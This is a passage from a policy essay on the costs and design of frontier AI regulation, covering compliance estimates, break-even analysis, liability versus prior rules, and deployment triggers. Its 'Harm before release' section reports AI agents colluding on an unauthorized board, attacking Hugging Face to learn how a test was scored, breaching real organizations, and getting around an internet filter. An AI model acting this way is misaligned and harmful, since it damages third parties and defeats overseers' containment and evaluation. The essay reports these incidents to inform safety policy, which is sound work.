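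In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projects savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses, public administrations and the public. That is more than half of the highest total cost the Commission estimated in 2021, though it called the proposal "targeted". The first estimate may have been too low or the second too generous, and the two also cover different years and payers. The Commission did no impact assessment for the proposal because, it said, there were no options it could meaningfully compare. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers a whole package of digital measures, not the AI Act alone.

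American estimates are no more certain. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews official estimates for new rules under California's privacy law, which cover ordinary businesses that process personal data. The state's economists expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year, at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart calculates that the same work would cost $17,760 with outside consultants at $148 an hour. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, describes some of the state's own expenses, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, as "unknown but potentially significant".

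The closest American estimate for frontier developers came from the Commerce Department, which proposed under President Biden that companies with the most advanced models report to it every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called the number far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company a year. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, so there are no company records to show which estimate was closer.

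Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their estimates of first-year compliance time for the federal rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbots have no records of real compliance work to consult, so the range mostly shows that nobody knows how long compliance would take. Official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

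### Why delay can cost the most

All of these sums are small compared with a leading developer's sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That is about $5.4 billion a month, more than a hundred times what the example measure costs in a year.

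A developer that holds back a new model for a month loses only the additional revenue that model would have brought, not its full $5.4 billion in monthly revenue, because its existing models stay on sale. Some of the additional revenue arrives later, from customers who were willing to wait, and the developer saves the computing it would have used to serve the rest. Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, or $540 million a month, and half of that would have gone on computing. The delay would then cost the developer about $270 million in profit, which is still more than five times the yearly cost of the example measure. The loss is larger if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

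The cost of a testing rule depends largely on whether testing delays the launch. If testers can work while other staff prepare the launch, the rule costs little more than the testers' pay. If they can start only when everything else is ready, a three-week test also means three weeks of lost sales. Earlier testing is cheaper but less reliable, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release.

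Measurements of losses from delay are scarce and come from interested parties. Technology startups in the EU and the United Kingdom lost an average of €94,000 to €322,000 each a year because regulation delayed their AI launches, according to a survey for the trade association ACT reported in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026). The survey covers small companies, so it offers little guidance on frontier developers.

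The developer's loss is also a poor guide to society's, because rivals gain most of what the developer loses and a customer who switches to a similar model gives up only the difference in quality. Delay deprives society of the good the new model would have done in the meantime. A month's delay does little harm if the model would only have produced slightly better marketing copy, but people could die if it would have sped up the search for new medicines.

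When a rule delays every developer, each one loses fewer customers than if it had delayed alone, because its rivals have to wait too, but users lose more, because they have no equally good model to turn to. A government that asked companies how much a delay would cost them might therefore overestimate the companies' losses, if each company imagined being held back alone, and underestimate the public's.

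If the rival is abroad, though, a government that counts only its own country's welfare will treat the lost profit as a real loss. And if customers move to a developer that takes fewer precautions, some of the danger moves with them, so the delay improves safety less than it seems to.

### How strict the requirement should be

Once a government has an estimate of the full cost, including the cost to users, it can tighten the requirement until the next dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, let x be yearly spending on safety, p(x) the yearly chance of the harm at that level of spending, and H the size of the harm. The total burden on society is

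x + p(x) × H

and, if each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, it is lowest where −p′(x) × H = 1. Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of harm for each extra dollar, which is negative because spending reduces the chance.

Suppose that a government could require stricter versions of the example measure, each $50 million a year more expensive than the last:

| Yearly spending | Yearly chance of a $100 billion harm | Expected harm | Harm prevented by the latest $50 million | Spending plus expected harm |
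|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.2% | $200 million | – | $200 million |
| $50 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| $100 million | 0.06% | $60 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| $150 million | 0.05% | $50 million | $10 million | $200 million |

The $50 million version is the best of these. Raising the cost to $100 million would prevent only $40 million more harm, so the second $50 million would do more good elsewhere. Looking only at totals can easily lead to too strict a rule, because the $100 million version prevents $140 million of harm overall and so looks worthwhile.

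Leaving out the cost to users has the same effect. If the example measure also blocked harmless requests worth $60 million a year, its full cost would be $110 million, more than the $100 million of harm it prevents. Counting every sale a developer loses to a rival as a loss to society overstates the cost and leads to rules that are too lax.

### When nobody knows the probability

The table depends on a column of probabilities that no one can supply for a real AI catastrophe. Break-even analysis avoids the need for an exact figure by working out how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost:

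required cut in the yearly chance = yearly cost / size of the harm

For the example measure, this is $50 million / $100 billion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The measure's benefits at least equal its cost if it prevents one such disaster or more every 2,000 years on average. Officials then only have to judge whether the true effect is likely to be above or below that threshold. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guidance to federal agencies, recommended this technique for cases where they cannot quantify important benefits.

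The answer depends on how large the danger was to begin with, since no measure can remove more risk than exists:

| Yearly chance without the measure | Share of the risk that the measure must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Cannot pay at this price |

Experts often find this question easier to answer. They may not know whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is 0.2% or 1%, but still have a reasonable idea whether a certain filter would stop a quarter of attackers.

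The size of the harm and the cost of delay both affect how much a measure must cut the risk to be worth its cost. For a $1 trillion harm, the required cut falls to 0.005 percentage points. With the original harm, if the example measure also delayed a release each year, at a cost to society of $250 million, its total cost would be $300 million and the required cut would rise to 0.3 points. That is more than the 0.2% risk in the example, so even a measure that eliminated the risk would not be worth its cost.

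### Objections and other standards

These calculations can seem arbitrary for a disaster that has never happened. If one analyst puts the yearly chance at 0.02% and another at 2%, their estimates of the benefits will differ a hundredfold, and there is no past record to correct either of them. Costs are easier to measure, so officials may give them more weight. Cost-benefit tests can also break down for the largest harms. In 2009, in work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected losses can grow without limit if the probability of extreme outcomes does not fall fast enough as they get worse. Any expense would then pass a cost-benefit test.

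These objections weaken a precise estimate of net benefit more than they weaken a break-even figure. If every plausible estimate of the effect is above 0.05 percentage points, the measure is worth taking even if experts disagree about the effect's size. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 0.5, the analysis cannot settle whether to take the measure. It still has some use, because a government that rejects the measure must believe that the effect is below 0.05, and others can challenge that belief.

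A regulator could instead set a fixed limit on tolerable risk. In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the harm in the example killed that many people, the developer would fail this test even with the $150 million version of the measure. The yearly chance is 1 in 500 without the measure, 1 in 1,000 with it, and 1 in 2,000 with the $150 million version. A regulator that applied the limit would have to forbid the model, whatever its benefits, until someone found a better precaution.

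With a fixed limit, someone must still choose the number and decide whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each stay just within a limit of 1 in 5,000, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 1 in 500. A fixed limit also requires a way to show that a model meets it. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of thousands of valves, but they have no such record for a new AI model. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

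British law also uses a more flexible standard, under which a company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This demands more than the cost-benefit rule. In the example, the second $50 million is 1.25 times the harm it prevents, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the developer would probably have to spend it. The third $50 million is five times the harm it prevents, and a court could rule either way.

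This standard therefore does not specify how much disproportion is too much. It also still requires at least rough estimates of both cost and risk, so that the two can be compared. And it permits any danger that remains after a company has taken every practicable precaution, even if that danger is very large. The Health and Safety Executive addresses this last problem by combining the two standards, so that companies must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and must also stay within the fixed limit, whatever the cost.

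The flexible half of that combination is currently easier to apply to frontier AI. A regulator can already ask a developer which precautions exist, what each would cost and why it has rejected some of them. But a developer has no accepted way to prove that its yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000.

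## Deciding whether the rule must apply before deployment

A government that has decided how much safety it wants can require developers to provide it in advance, or let them choose their own precautions and make them pay if harm occurs. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two approaches in the early 1980s for accidents of every kind. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) bases the choice on four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

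### Shavell's four questions

Liability leaves precautions to the people who take the risk, which is an advantage when they understand it best. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree in the backyard and hits a neighbor's garage. No agency could judge that danger as well as the person cutting down the tree. Similarly, a frontier developer knows how it trained its model and what its own tests found. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. But the harm also depends on things outside the company, such as which groups are trying to make a biological weapon or how well a power grid resists attack, and a government may know more about those. A government can also collect incident reports from every developer, while each developer sees mainly its own.

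It is easier to see that a company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell notes that hotel fires, dam collapses and explosions can cost more than the company responsible owns, as the $100 billion harm in the example would. Even a developer with a market value of several hundred billion dollars might be unable to pay, because that value depends on expected profits, and a disaster bad enough to bring a $100 billion claim might also end those profits.

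Victims are least likely to sue when they cannot trace the harm, when it appears only years later, or when it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a case worthwhile. Shavell gives the example of a lung cancer that could come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Harm from a stranger's misuse of an AI model can also be hard to trace. Tracing is easier when the developer's own agents cause the harm, because the developer has records of what they did.

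Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers get involved only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This matters less than usual for frontier AI because there are so few companies to inspect, at most 15 by the Commerce Department's earlier estimate.

Liability therefore has a modest advantage in knowledge and administrative cost. For the largest harms, prior regulation has a bigger advantage, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage and may not be sued. Shavell suggests that countries already roughly follow this pattern, regulating explosives and dangerous drugs in advance and leaving falling trees to the courts, although interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

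### Why a rule and liability can work better together

Shavell's 1983 paper turns the comparison into a model. A party spends x on care, which reduces the chance of an accident, p(x). The harm, h, differs between parties. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across all of them. Society wants each party to minimize x + p(x) × h, the same total that a regulator uses to choose the best standard. A party that faces only liability minimizes something smaller:

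x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues, y is the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The developer in the example therefore treats a $100 billion harm as if it were $10 billion (0.5 × $20 billion).

A regulator that can't observe h has to set one standard for all developers. Suppose two developers can buy successive versions of the example measure. Each version costs $50 million more than the last, and they cut the yearly chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%, then to 0.06%, then to 0.05%. One developer's model could do $20 billion of harm and the other's $180 billion. The average is $100 billion, so the best uniform standard is still to spend $50 million. The developer with the less dangerous model then spends $50 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. The other developer also stops at $50 million, although spending another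 $50 million would prevent a further $72 million of expected harm.

Liability alone does worse than the uniform standard in this case. With $20 billion in assets and a 50% chance of having to pay, each developer behaves as if the harm were $10 billion, and neither spends anything on safety. Spending and expected harm total $400 million a year, compared with $300 million under the uniform standard and $248 million if each developer did what was best for society. But if both developers could pay in full and faced an 80% chance of having to, the dangerous one would spend $100 million and the other nothing. The total under liability alone would then be $248 million, which no uniform standard can achieve.

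Using both can be better than either. Each party must meet the standard and also pay for any harm, so it spends whichever is greater, the amount the standard requires or the amount that fear of lawsuits would make it spend. Shavell illustrates this with parties whose possible harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000:

| Assets | Chance of suit | Best standard without liability | Best standard with liability | Parties that the joint standard affects |
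|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $86.12 | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $86.12 | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | $86.12 | All |

The best standard is lower when liability also applies, because the standard then affects only the less dangerous parties. If there is no liability and the regulator relaxes the standard, everyone takes less care, including the most dangerous parties. If liability is strong, the dangerous parties keep spending because they fear lawsuits, and only the less dangerous ones cut back. The regulator can therefore set the standard for the less dangerous parties. In the second row, these parties have possible harms between $10,000 and about $31,000, and a standard of $76 is about right for their average of roughly $20,000.

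In the last row, the standard does not fall because liability is too weak to add anything to the rule. It would not lead any party to spend more than $86.12. The parties in that row have assets that cover 60% of the largest harm, and a frontier developer facing a $100 billion claim could cover a smaller share. A government should therefore not relax a rule against catastrophe just because victims can sue. It has more reason to relax a rule against smaller harms, such as fraud that costs victims a few million dollars. Even then, the developer must remain liable after it has complied, which a broad safe harbor would prevent.

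Shavell also adds a component of harm whose size only the regulator knows. It is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and the parties assume the average of $10,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best joint standard is $70 if the component is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is $0, no standard is needed, because fear of lawsuits already makes the parties too careful. A regulator with good evidence that developers underestimate a danger thus has a reason to be stricter, even when developers can pay for most of the harm.

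### Models in which people learn about the danger

In Shavell's model, nobody learns anything over time. But people learn how dangerous a new technology is by waiting or by using it, so a government must also decide how much use to allow before it knows the danger. Four recent models of this problem imply different policies.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capability, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to go back. People learn only by waiting, since every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. It is best for society to adopt the new technology in a sector when

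αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the output that the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how quickly it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not then switch back. The bracket contains the permanent loss, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's benefit. The discount rate, ρ, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N, are used to convert future losses into present value.

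As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors pass the test, so adoption should begin slowly in the safest sectors and speed up later. Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order if the technology harms them least in the sectors where it harms society most. A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows with it and a short delay gives up little compared with the later gains.

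In an illustrative calculation, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to disaster, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption is slow partly because the estimated chance of disaster falls slowly. By their formula, it is still about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. These parameters are guesses. The model also assumes that people learn equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so a decade without a disaster would count as evidence of safety even if nobody had used the technology.

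Sector-specific taxes could produce the ideal pace, but the government would need detailed information about the damage in each sector. A simpler policy bans the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves other sectors free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy always improves on no regulation.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that people learn about harm through use. A developer can release a model to everyone or try it on a limited group, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal whether the model is harmful. After the trial, the developer releases or withdraws it. Let u be the value of the model to a user, I the expected harm to that user, and E the expected harm that each user's access does to every other person. With N people in the country, immediate release is good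 for society if

u − I ≥ (N + χ) × E

where χ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the harm the developer suffers itself. The developer compares u − I with only χ × E, and it also underestimates E. It therefore releases too often, and when it does run a trial it exposes too many people.

A tax equal to the actual harm would correct this if the developer and society agreed about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Suppose a release is worth $150 million and society expects it to cause $200 million of harm. A developer that expects only $20 million of harm will go ahead, even if it knows it must pay for all the harm it causes. The government could instead charge for expected harm in advance, but an optimistic developer also overestimates how likely a trial is to end in approval, so the right charge depends on what it privately believes. If the regulator asks what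 the developer believes, the developer can pretend to be pessimistic and pay less. If the regulator charges everyone the same amount per user, the charge can be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator decide twice. It first permits release or limits the developer to a trial of a fixed size, and after the trial it approves or withdraws the model. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, and the approach still works when the developer can't pay for all the harm. If a release couldn't be reversed, a trial would be pointless because nobody could act on the result, and the regulator should forbid any model whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible because the developer can't retrieve the copies.

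The argument against taxes applies only to a constant charge per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the permitted trial would work as well, though such a tax is effectively a prohibition. They also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same procedure keeps good models off the market.

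A trial also provides little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe. After a full year of unrestricted use without a catastrophe, the probability that it is dangerous should fall only from 50% to 49.95%. A trial meant to guard against catastrophe therefore has to test for warning signs, such as the ability to plan an attack. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which Anthropic ran voluntarily, as an example of the kind of trial they have in mind.

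### Why one model favors liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Gans considers researchers who can improve either of two competing technologies. Either technology may prove harmful, and the harm appears only when people use it. Gans compares four policies a government might adopt once it knows that one technology is harmful. Liability does at least as well as a tax on the technology, a tax does at least as well as a ban on using it, and a ban on research comes last.

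A ban does badly because more research can make a harmful technology worth using. Suppose a technology does 15 units of harm and provides 10 units of benefit after one improvement and 20 after two. Society should avoid the first version, which loses 5 overall, and use the second, which gains 5. A tax of 15 achieves both, while a ban on use also blocks the second version. A ban on research is worse because people keep using the first version and nobody develops the second. The tax covers only known harm, so it pushes people toward a rival technology as if it were safe, even though nobody knows its dangers yet. Liability is better than the tax because it covers harm from the rival too.

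*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose expansion nobody can reverse. People learn about the technology both by waiting and by expanding it. The developer gives less weight to harm than society does, or more weight to gains, and may also know more than the regulator, which doesn't know how much more. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it had direct control, forbids the developer to go faster, and revises the limit as evidence arrives.

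The developer can still expand more slowly than the limit allows. It may have learned something worrying, or it may expect to learn more soon and want to avoid an expansion it couldn't reverse. Because the developer is keener on expansion than society is, any caution it finds worthwhile is worthwhile for society too. This is why the limit gives the best guaranteed result across everything the developer might know or want. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. A regulator that chooses the best guarantee may be more cautious than one that aims for the best average result, and the theorem does not determine how high a real limit should be.

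| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they undo a mistake? | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not always | Taxes by sector, or temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | By using it on a trial group | Yes, in the main version | A compulsory trial, then approval or withdrawal |
| Gans | By using it | Yes, at no cost | Liability |
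| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways | No | A limit on the speed of expansion |

Gans's distinctive assumption is that mistakes are cheap to correct. Users can abandon a harmful technology without cost, and the harm never exceeds the value of a sufficiently improved version, so whoever profits from that version can afford to pay for the harm. If the harm were 25 in the example above, even the second version would lose 5, and Gans acknowledges that greater harm strengthens the case for a ban. Gans leaves irreversible decisions to later work.

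The model by Guerreiro and colleagues also allows withdrawal, but it differs from Gans's because its developers are too optimistic, while everyone in Gans's model starts with the same beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the danger, and courts can enforce payment. A government choosing between these models has to judge whether it could reverse the harm it fears, and whether developers take that harm as seriously as the government does.

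### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Governments often can't answer those questions yet, which is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues and the Carnegie report both describe. The case for waiting is that an early rule may entrench a poor practice. Ziosi and colleagues give this worry some support. They expect California's first decisions, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to demand, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and they note that its law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. A mistake in one state's law could therefore spread to others.

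Anthropic's filters show what entrenchment might cost, since a rule that prescribed the first design would have kept developers from switching to the much cheaper second one. Suppose that the example measure will cost $10 million in a year's time instead of $50 million, and still prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Over ten years, without discounting, a government's choices compare as follows:

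| Choice | Net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Require the $50 million version now and never revise the rule | 10 × $50 million = $500 million |
| Wait a year, then require the $10 million version | 9 × $90 million = $810 million |
| Require the measure now and switch to the cheaper version after a year | $50 million + $810 million = $860 million |

Waiting is better than adopting a rule that nobody can change, but worse than adopting one that the government revises. The case for delay therefore depends on how hard the early rule would be to amend. The case is weaker if the rule states a required result, or if it expires unless the legislature renews it.

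The argument against waiting is that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, but nobody can recall a published set of weights or bring back people who died in an attack. This matters more as the danger grows. In the table, waiting beats the permanent rule by $310 million because the measure prevents only $100 million of expected harm a year. If it prevented more than $410 million a year, even the permanent, expensive rule would be better than a year's delay. To do that, the measure would have to cut the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.41 percentage points, instead of 0.1. Experts disagree by more than the gap between those two figures, so the calculation can't settle whether to wait, but it shows that someone who recommends waiting has to believe the reduction would be below 0.41 points.

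California's disclosure law is meant to make waiting more productive. A disclosure requirement is easy to reverse and helps legislators write a better rule later. It prevents an attack in the meantime only if the developer or an official acts on the information. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that the evidence has already changed, since models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. For dangers of that kind, the first signs of a problem have already appeared.

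### Harm before release

Several of the 2026 incidents happened while developers were still testing or training their models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

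Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent also got around a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training more widely. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

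A rule that requires safeguards only at release would not have prevented an escape during testing or training. It could even make one more likely if it requires developers to test for hacking ability before release. Developers would then run more tests in which agents try to break into computers, and in each test an agent could reach a real target. A law that requires these tests therefore also needs to require developers to isolate them.

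None of these incidents caused anything close to $100 billion in harm, and liability may be adequate for incidents of their size. By 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and a large developer can afford to compensate a company for a break-in. The argument for a rule that applies before deployment is that a more capable model could escape in the same way and do far more damage.

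### Training, internal use or release

A government can make a duty begin when a developer starts training a model, first uses it internally, or releases it to the public.

If the duty begins with training, it can cover theft of the weights and escapes by agents that are still learning. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a regulator can know about one before it starts. But nobody knows at that point what the finished model will be able to do, so the rule will cover some models that prove harmless, and developers could not meet a demand for proof of safety. Duties at this stage have to concern the conditions of training, such as how well the developer guards the weights and whether agents can reach the internet. Developers can take such precautions while training continues, whereas an approval that holds up the whole run leaves expensive computers idle.

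By the time a developer starts using a model internally, it can test the model for dangerous abilities. Staff may be about to give the model access to company code, internal networks or the training of the next model, and a failure could spread through all of them before any customer sees it. But it is hard to decide when internal use begins. Developers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and an engineer who asks one to fix a program is both testing it and using it. A workable rule could name a specific event, such as the first time an agent can act on the company's systems without a person approving each step. Outsiders can't see that event, so the regulator would depend on company records, inspections or employees who report violations.

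Release is much easier to observe. It is also the right trigger for precautions against misuse by customers, since a filter on users' requests is useless until there are users. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw the model later, but for one that publishes the weights, release is the last opportunity to prevent misuse. A delay also harms the public most at this point, because everyone who would have used the model has to wait.

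A government can combine these triggers, and it does better to match each duty to the stage at which the danger appears than to choose one date for everything. Security and isolation requirements should apply from the start of training, tests for dangerous abilities before substantial internal use, and misuse filters at release. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could apply at any of these stages, because their measure of expansion covers development as well as deployment. For example, a regulator could cap the size of the next training run or the number of agents working without supervision, and raise the cap as test results arrive. Each added stage gives the developer more to prove and the regulator more to check, so an early duty should cover only dangers that can arise that early.

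### When liability is enough

A government can check whether liability alone would persuade a developer to take a precaution. It will if

d × q × min(h, y) + r ≥ c

Here d is the developer's own estimate of how much the precaution cuts the yearly chance of harm, r is the yearly gain from customers, c is the yearly cost, and the other symbols are Shavell's. The example measure fails this test, with $15 million on the left and $50 million on the right. A fraud filter might cost $15 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss by one percentage point. If the developer has a 90% chance of having to pay, the filter saves it $18 million in expected damages, so it will adopt the filter without a rule. If it believes the filter cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point, it expects to save $1.8 million and won't adopt it. Liability can therefore fail to motivate even a solvent developer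 that victims can easily sue, if the developer doesn't believe in the danger.

A government needs a prior rule when a precaution is worth its cost to society and at least one of these conditions is severe enough to make the developer decline it:

- The harm could greatly exceed what the developer can pay.
- Victims probably couldn't trace the harm or prove who caused it.
- The developer thinks the danger much smaller than the evidence suggests.

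A rule must also apply before deployment when money could not compensate for the harm and nobody could stop it once it began, as with a pathogen that spreads from person to person. In all these cases, the regulator must be able to specify a precaution or a result that would reduce the danger. If it can't, it can still limit how fast developers expand until someone finds one.

Liability is enough when the developer can pay, victims can identify it, both sides take the risk seriously, and withdrawing or correcting the model ends the harm. It works especially well when the right precaution varies between products in ways an agency can't see. Bad travel advice from a chatbot meets these conditions, while help with an attack on a power grid fails most of them. A single model can do both, so its developer may need a rule that applies before deployment for the attack risk, but only the threat of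 a lawsuit for the travel advice.

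## Setting the start date and the lead time

A rule that applies before deployment needs a start date. If the precaution already exists, the lead time only has to cover installation. Many precautions need research first, and a developer has little reason to pay for that research until it is sure the rule will take effect.

### Why developers wait for certainty

Suppose the example measure needs $60 million of research before anyone can use it. Without a rule, no developer would do the research, because the finished measure would cost $50 million a year to run and bring in only $15 million a year in sales and avoided damages.

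Now suppose that the government has announced a deadline. In the first period, the developer either does the research or waits. At the start of the second, the government either enforces the deadline or postpones it. The invented figures are:

- Research done in time costs $60 million.
- If the developer waits and the government enforces the deadline, it pays $80 million for hurried research and $40 million in fines, or $120 million in all.
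- If the government postpones the deadline, a developer that waited pays nothing. One that prepared has wasted its $60 million, because models will have changed too much by the next deadline for the research to be of use.

The running cost doesn't affect the choice, since the developer pays it only if the rule binds. If s is the probability that the deadline slips, preparing is cheaper when

60 < (1 − s) × 120

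which means when s is below 50%. A developer that thinks postponement more likely than that will wait. Raising the fine to $100 million would move the threshold to two thirds. So would research that kept half its value after a postponement.

The developers' choices can also affect s, so their expectations about each other can be self-fulfilling. If no developer is ready, enforcement might take every new model off the market, which a government would hesitate to do. Suppose it postpones the deadline with a probability of 80% if no developer is ready and 30% if at least one is. A developer that expects its rivals to prepare faces an average cost of 0.7 × $120 million = $84 million from waiting, so it prepares too. A developer that expects them all to wait faces an average cost of only 0.2 × $120 million = $24 million, so it also waits, and the government probably postpones the deadline.

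A reward for being ready first can make preparing less costly than waiting. If enforcement would bring the only prepared developer $60 million in profit from its rivals' customers, preparing would cost that developer 60 − 0.7 × 60 = $18 million on average, compared with $24 million for waiting.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

American air pollution law once required emission controls only after the technology was available. In the 1950s, county lawyers told Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County official, that he could not require the controls on cars until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). That condition gave carmakers a reason not to produce one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for allegedly colluding to keep clean technology off the market and settled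 the same year, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Customers weren't asking for the technology either. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that individual buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars and that government therefore had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

Congress then turned to a **technology-forcing rule**, which sets a deadline for a result that no product in widespread use can yet achieve. The National Research Council's definition also requires that someone has shown the result to be feasible in an experiment or pilot. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief sponsor in the Senate, said that industries would have to do "what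 seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them, and the agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. By early 1973, Honda and the maker of Mazda cars had passed the EPA's tests for the 1975 limits, which made it harder for the American companies to claim that the limits were impossible to meet. The agency nevertheless set weaker interim limits for 1975.

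Even the weaker limits led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. The share of new cars sold in the United States with one rose from zero in 1974 to more than 80% in 1975, according to the National Research Council. Lead made the converters less effective, so they needed unleaded gasoline, and the EPA had to regulate fuel as well as cars.

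In 1977, Congress postponed the car emissions limit for unburned fuel to 1980 and the other two limits to 1981, and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*). In 1981, 69% of new cars had the more advanced equipment needed to control all three pollutants. The EPA later estimated that the 90% reductions had added $746 to the cost of a car. Cars today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, though much of that improvement came from later and stricter rules.

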